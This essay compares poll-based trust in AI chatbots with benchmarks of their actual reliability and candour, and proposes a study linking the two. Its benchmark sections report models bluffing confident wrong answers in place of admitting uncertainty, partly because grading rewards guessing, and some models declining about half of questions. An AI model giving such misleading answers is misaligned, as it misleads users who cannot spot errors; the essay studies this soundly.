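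Finally, people in different countries may answer surveys differently. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence (a tendency to agree with survey statements) in China than in the US, though perhaps because many of their questions were about American politics. If 40% of people in each of two countries trust chatbots, but acquiescence adds 4 points in one and 12 in the other, the results would be 44% and 52%, and a ranking would show a difference in trust that doesn't exist. Some populations may also choose the ends of a scale more often, or the middle.

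Such habits could even make the relationship between trust and use look stronger than it is. The chart that The Decoder describes has an R² of 0.81, which means that differences in trust statistically account for 81% of the variation in use between markets. But if people in some countries are more inclined to say yes to everything, they will report both more trust and more use, which will inflate the R².

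Comparing two answers within each country removes much of this problem, because a general readiness to express trust should raise both. In the 2025 survey, the Reuters Institute found that fewer people trusted ChatGPT than trusted the news in every country except Argentina. If Argentines were just readier to express trust, they would have rated the news higher too, and ChatGPT would still have trailed it. The comparison is therefore better evidence than a ranking of countries by trust that Argentines view ChatGPT unusually favourably, at least relative to the news.

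## What public belief shows about actual reliability

Argentines may think unusually well of ChatGPT, but their poll responses can't show whether it deserves their trust. Finding that out requires testing it on questions with known answers. To measure whether a model is honest about its limits, the test must also record what it does when it can't answer a question correctly.

### Measuring candour in a model

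Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. Of the other 40, the bold model answers 25 wrongly and declines 15, while the cautious model answers 5 wrongly and declines 35. Candour is the share of those 40 questions that a model declines or flags, which is 37.5% (15/40) for the bold model and 87.5% (35/40) for the cautious one.

Real models can differ just as much. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, two small models from 2024, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave acceptable answers equally often, but Gemma gave nearly twice as many false ones.

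| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (imaginary) | 60% | 25% | 15% | 37.5% |
| Cautious (imaginary) | 60% | 5% | 35% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 51% |

A general question about trust could easily miss this difference or even reverse it. A person might put all 100 questions to both imaginary models and notice only one in five of the wrong answers. The bold model would disappoint them 20 times, with 5 errors and 15 refusals, and the cautious model 36 times, with 1 error and 35 refusals. The cautious model would look worse, although 92% of its answers are right (60 of 65), compared with 71% of the bold model's (60 of 85).

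The cautious model looks better only to people who notice errors and dislike them more than refusals. If a noticed error bothers them three times as much as a refusal, they have to notice more than a third of the errors to prefer the cautious model.

### Current results on a test that rewards declining

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a large test of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.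 If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking, the question counts as not attempted.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies with each of these grades, in that order, the three main scores are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Apart from partly correct answers, the hallucination rate is the opposite of candour. The bold model's rate is 62.5% and its net score is 35, while the cautious model's are 12.5% and 55. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives a hallucination rate of 88% for that model, which means that when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. The name makes it easy to mistake this figure for the share of all its answers that were false.

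When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and Grok 4 about 39. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The best net score at launch was 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, has a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Easier questions can't explain the rise, because models score about 2 points lower on average on the new question set (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

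The most accurate model is not the most candid about what it doesn't know. Fable 5.2 has the best overall score, but since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it must give wrong answers to about 12 of every 100 questions. It fails to get 21 right, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Allowing for rounding, the rate is between 51% and 63%, which means that when the model doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not.

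Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its accuracy can't be much above 66%, or it would be among the top three on net score. Someone who never checks answers might be better off with Carbon, while someone who checks everything might prefer Fable. Few poll respondents could have chosen between them, because Google had released Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) appeared in late October.

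AI models can evidently become more candid about their limits quickly. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in September 2026, has a hallucination rate of 4%, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro less than a year earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's higher overall score partly to this drop.

A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably knows few of the answers. Models can also decline too often. In *KGHaluBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined to answer about half the questions. The researchers recommend that models at least suggest where to look when they can't answer.

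Question wording affects models' candour too. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models with questions about concepts that don't exist. The models treated the concepts as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they exist, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they mean, which implies that they exist. Models that declined more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones, so part of their apparent candour was general reluctance to answer. Artificial Analysis now also tests whether a model's decision stays the same when the options change position or the question is negated, much as Hill and Roberts did with people.

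None of these figures is the error rate that a typical user experiences. AA-Omniscience tells models to decline when unsure, which most users don't do, and it asks expert questions without allowing a web search. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. The exam tests consistency rather than candour, but its questions are probably closer to those most people ask.

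### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame much of the bluffing on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average if it always guesses.

If the cautious model guessed on the 35 questions it had declined and got one in five right, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 67%, putting it ahead of the bold model on most leaderboards. Its wrong answers would also rise from 5 to 33, and its net score on AA-Omniscience, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, would fall from 55 to 34. Under that rule, a guess with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above one half.

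Grading explains why bluffing persists, but Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect a model that has completed only this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

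Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and a developer benefits from blaming benchmarks that the whole field uses. Their arithmetic is still correct, but it doesn't show how much of the bluffing comes from grading. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes other explanations, including a proof that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every possible input, and evidence that the people who rate answers during training prefer answers that agree with them.

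Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to score answers differently, because a few specialised hallucination tests won't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has taken a small step in that direction. In its October 2026 index of overall ability, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. If both scores enter the index directly, even that 5% is enough to make guessing a net loss for the cautious model. If it always guessed, it would gain 0.7 points from extra right answers but lose 4.4 because its hallucination rate would rise from 12.5% to 100%.

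### What people can tell from an answer

A model's internal confidence may be a fair guide to whether its answer is right, even if the answer doesn't show that confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the same answers.

The researchers measured the models' internal confidence without asking the models to describe it. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 assigned to each option and treated the most likely option as the model's answer. For trivia questions, they had GPT-4o-mini give a short answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence.

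They then recruited 301 Americans through Prolific. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and, in most cases, an explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing the model's internal probability.

The researchers scored both kinds of confidence on calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the gap for that group is 0.30. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

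| Model and whose confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: the model's | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| GPT-3.5: people's, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| GPT-3.5: people's, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2: the model's | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| PaLM2: people's, ordinary explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| PaLM2: people's, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini: the model's | 0.141 | 0.781 |
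| GPT-4o-mini: people's, ordinary explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| GPT-4o-mini: people's, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell the models' right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. Expertise didn't seem to help. With GPT-3.5, people who thought they knew a topic well scored 0.600 at telling right answers from wrong ones and the others scored 0.579, a difference that could be due to chance.

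People also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the size of that error partly reflects the researchers' decision to include many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o-mini got 85% right in a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who knew that the model usually gets trivia right would therefore have looked overconfident. The selection is less of a problem for the discrimination scores, which depend on how people rank answers rather than how high their ratings are overall.

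### Longer answers and matched wording

In a second experiment, with 179 of the 301 participants, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in a long explanation, a short one or a single sentence with no reasons. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, and the short ones 24 to 34.

People's confidence rose and fell with the wording, as it should if they take the wording seriously. But longer explanations also raised their confidence without helping them judge. Average discrimination was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare sentences, and the evidence moderately favoured no real difference. If chatbots write longer answers, trust in them could rise even if their accuracy stays the same.

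The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's confidence, so "I am sure" could appear with an answer in which the model's confidence was low. To estimate what would happen if wording matched confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two agreed. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that. Among these ratings, people's calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, although their discrimination remained worse than the models' own.

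This was a simulation, and nobody used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the results look better. For GPT-3.5, calibration error averaged 0.203 and discrimination averaged 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried. Both figures are worse than those in the table but still better than those for ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and more natural wording gave similar results.

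Judging the model more accurately didn't help people answer the questions themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is useful mainly to someone who knows the subject or can look the answer up.

The models are now several generations old, so the size of the gaps may have changed. The main finding probably still held in mid-2025, when participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues scored about 0.55 on the same measure of discrimination. That experiment differed from the original study in that each person saw one answer and the confidence labels were random, so it couldn't test the more hopeful finding that people judge better when a model's wording matches its confidence.

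### Checking AI answers about the news

News is one subject with both polls and an outside check of AI answers. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For the report, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

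The 45% figure combines different faults. A missing or misleading source is a failing, but the information itself may be right. So the 20% figure is the relevant one to compare with a poll question about inaccurate news.

If one answer in five has a major inaccuracy, someone who reads ten answers has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of encountering at least one. Yet in Pew's survey that August, about half of those who got news from chatbots said they rarely or never noticed inaccurate news there, or weren't sure. This suggests that people miss many errors, as we would expect from the experiments by Steyvers and Warren. It isn't proof, because most of these chatbot users got news that way only rarely, and their questions may have been easier than the journalists'.

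The audit is also a limited measure of candour. The assistants hardly ever declined a question, which is a bad sign if a fifth of their answers had major inaccuracies, but the headline figures don't separate false statements with a warning from those without one. Broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their journalism. The audit covered the assistants of spring 2025, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

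### Do polls track improvements?

Quinnipiac's trust figure barely changed, from 22% in April 2025 to 21% in March 2026. If both polls were about as precise as the later one, the true change was probably between −5 and +3 points. Models improved over roughly the same period. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 39% in November 2025 and, according to Artificial Analysis, 56% by March 2026.

Gemini 3 Pro, the model with 56% accuracy, nearly always gave a wrong answer rather than declining when it couldn't answer correctly, so someone who cared mainly about candour had little reason to trust it more. Other models did this less often, and the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed in April was 17%, but most people don't choose a chatbot from a leaderboard. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the public was simply ignoring progress.

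Improvements are also hard to see. If a chatbot's errors fell from 25 per 100 answers to 15, someone who catches one in five errors would notice 3 instead of 5. Spread over weeks of use, that difference may be too small to change anyone's answer from "only some of the time" to "most of the time".

Other answers in the same Quinnipiac University polls did change. The share of Americans who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Trust in AI information therefore doesn't seem to follow use or general opinion very closely. People can sensibly use a source they don't fully trust, as long as they check what matters, though a Quinnipiac professor called the combination of growing use and low trust a striking contradiction.

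Gallup asked how well AI performs particular tasks compared with people. Between 2023 and 2026, the share saying AI does worse fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. Most of the shift was to "about as well as people" rather than "better". For helping students with homework, the share saying "better" rose from 26% to 29%.

These changes are small for three years of rapid progress, but they are in the right direction. Opinion of AI's effects was about the same at the end of those three years as at the start. The share saying that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% by 2025 and rose back to 39% in 2026. Comparing the task results with only the last year of that trend would make it look as though people had turned against AI while coming to think better of its abilities.

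A question about a specific task therefore measures perceived performance better than a question about AI in general. But Gallup's questions compare AI with people, so the answers could change because respondents think less of human advisers. The questions also don't measure candour. Respondents might rate AI above both a financial adviser who says "I'd need to look into that" and one who invents an answer, but for different reasons.

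### Believing that AI is accurate and relying on it

Someone can believe that AI is more accurate than a person and still not want to rely on it alone. When Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81% said they would prefer to rely on both AI and a human, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone.

Wanting both an AI and a human to check a scan can be rational, though another Quinnipiac professor saw it as a sign of the lack of trust in AI found throughout the poll. Suppose the AI misses 5% of tumours, the human misses 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a doctor follows up whenever either of them finds something, only 0.5% of tumours (0.05 × 0.10) will be missed. Real mistakes are rarely unrelated, because some tumours are hard for anyone to see, and two readers may raise more false alarms. Still,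 a human can catch some tumours that a more accurate AI misses.

The choice of the 14% who would rely only on a human is harder to explain by accuracy, since the human in the question was less accurate. Some may not have accepted that premise. Others may want somebody who can explain the result, take their history into account or answer for a mistake. This preference was more common among people with household incomes under $50,000 (20%) than among those with incomes over $200,000 (8%).

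Low reliance is therefore poor evidence that people think AI is inaccurate. Reliance can also depend on whether an AI tool discloses its limits. If a tool reliably flagged its uncertain readings, a radiologist could concentrate on those scans, and a patient who chose "both" might be happy with that arrangement. A poll would need to describe the arrangement to find out.

### What polls can still establish

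Polls are a poor measure of how reliable AI is, but they are well suited to several other questions, such as what people experience when they use AI outside the laboratory. AA-Omniscience doesn't cover what happens when a parent asks a vague question about a fever, but pollsters can ask the parent whether the answer was confusing, whether they acted on it and whether it later turned out to be wrong. People can't report errors they didn't notice, so their answers are better evidence that a problem exists than of how often it occurs.

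Polls also show what people expect from chatbots. For example, a developer deciding when to display a warning needs to know how many users believe chatbots look up answers in a database.

Polls can also show what people want companies to disclose. Quinnipiac University found that 76% of Americans think businesses are not open enough about how they use AI, while 12% think they are. Respondents don't need to know any model's error rate to think this. But because the question is about businesses, it doesn't show how many people want a chatbot to admit doubt. The survey by Warren and colleagues is better evidence of that.

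### A study that would link belief and performance

To find out how poll answers relate to a model's actual candour, researchers would need to ask people a poll question and also test how well those same people judge a model's answers. A single study could do both. Steyvers and colleagues had participants judge answers whose correctness was known, but didn't compare those judgements with responses to a standard poll question. Pollsters ask the question but don't test respondents' judgement.

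A survey could start with 3,000 adults from a probability panel, including people who have never used a chatbot. A random half would get NORC's trust question and the other half Quinnipiac's. Everyone would then answer a direct question about whether chatbots usually say so when they can't find a reliable answer, with "not sure" as an option.

Next, each person would read 20 real exchanges from one of three chatbots, again assigned at random. The questions should be ones that people commonly ask, and experts should have checked the answers beforehand. The researchers would select the exchanges to give these totals:

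| Chatbot | Right | Wrong | Declined | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 12 | 5 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Cautious | 12 | 1 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Knowledgeable | 16 | 1 | 3 | 75% |

Participants would estimate the probability that each answer was right. Afterwards, they would answer the trust and candour questions again, this time about the chatbot they had just seen.

The first round of answers would show what probabilities the poll options correspond to. If people who have "some trust" give the AI's answers an average 60% chance of being right, and those who choose "most of the time" give them 75%, the researchers could use these probabilities to compare the two pollsters' scales. They could also check whether people who trust AI more are better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

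The second round would test whether the questions detect candour. The bold and cautious chatbots are equally accurate, so the cautious one should score higher on a trust question that is sensitive to candour. With 1,000 people per chatbot and opinion evenly divided, the difference would need to be about 4.4 percentage points to be statistically significant, or perhaps 5.5 after weighting.

The knowledgeable chatbot is included to detect a mistake people are likely to make. Like the bold chatbot, it declines only three questions, but it has far fewer errors to admit. If people rate the two as equally candid, they are counting refusals without considering how many each chatbot should have made.

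Before the second round, pollsters should tell a random half of each group which answers were correct. If the candour question distinguishes the bold chatbot from the knowledgeable one only in that half, the problem is that people don't notice errors, and better wording won't fix it. If the question doesn't distinguish them even when people know the correct answers, pollsters need a different question. The *System Hallucination Scale*, which measures how reliable people think a model is, could serve as a comparison.

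Twenty exchanges in one sitting are no substitute for months of use, and people may read more carefully when researchers ask them for probabilities. Repeating the study every year with current chatbots and a new sample would show whether changes in the poll answers follow changes in the models.
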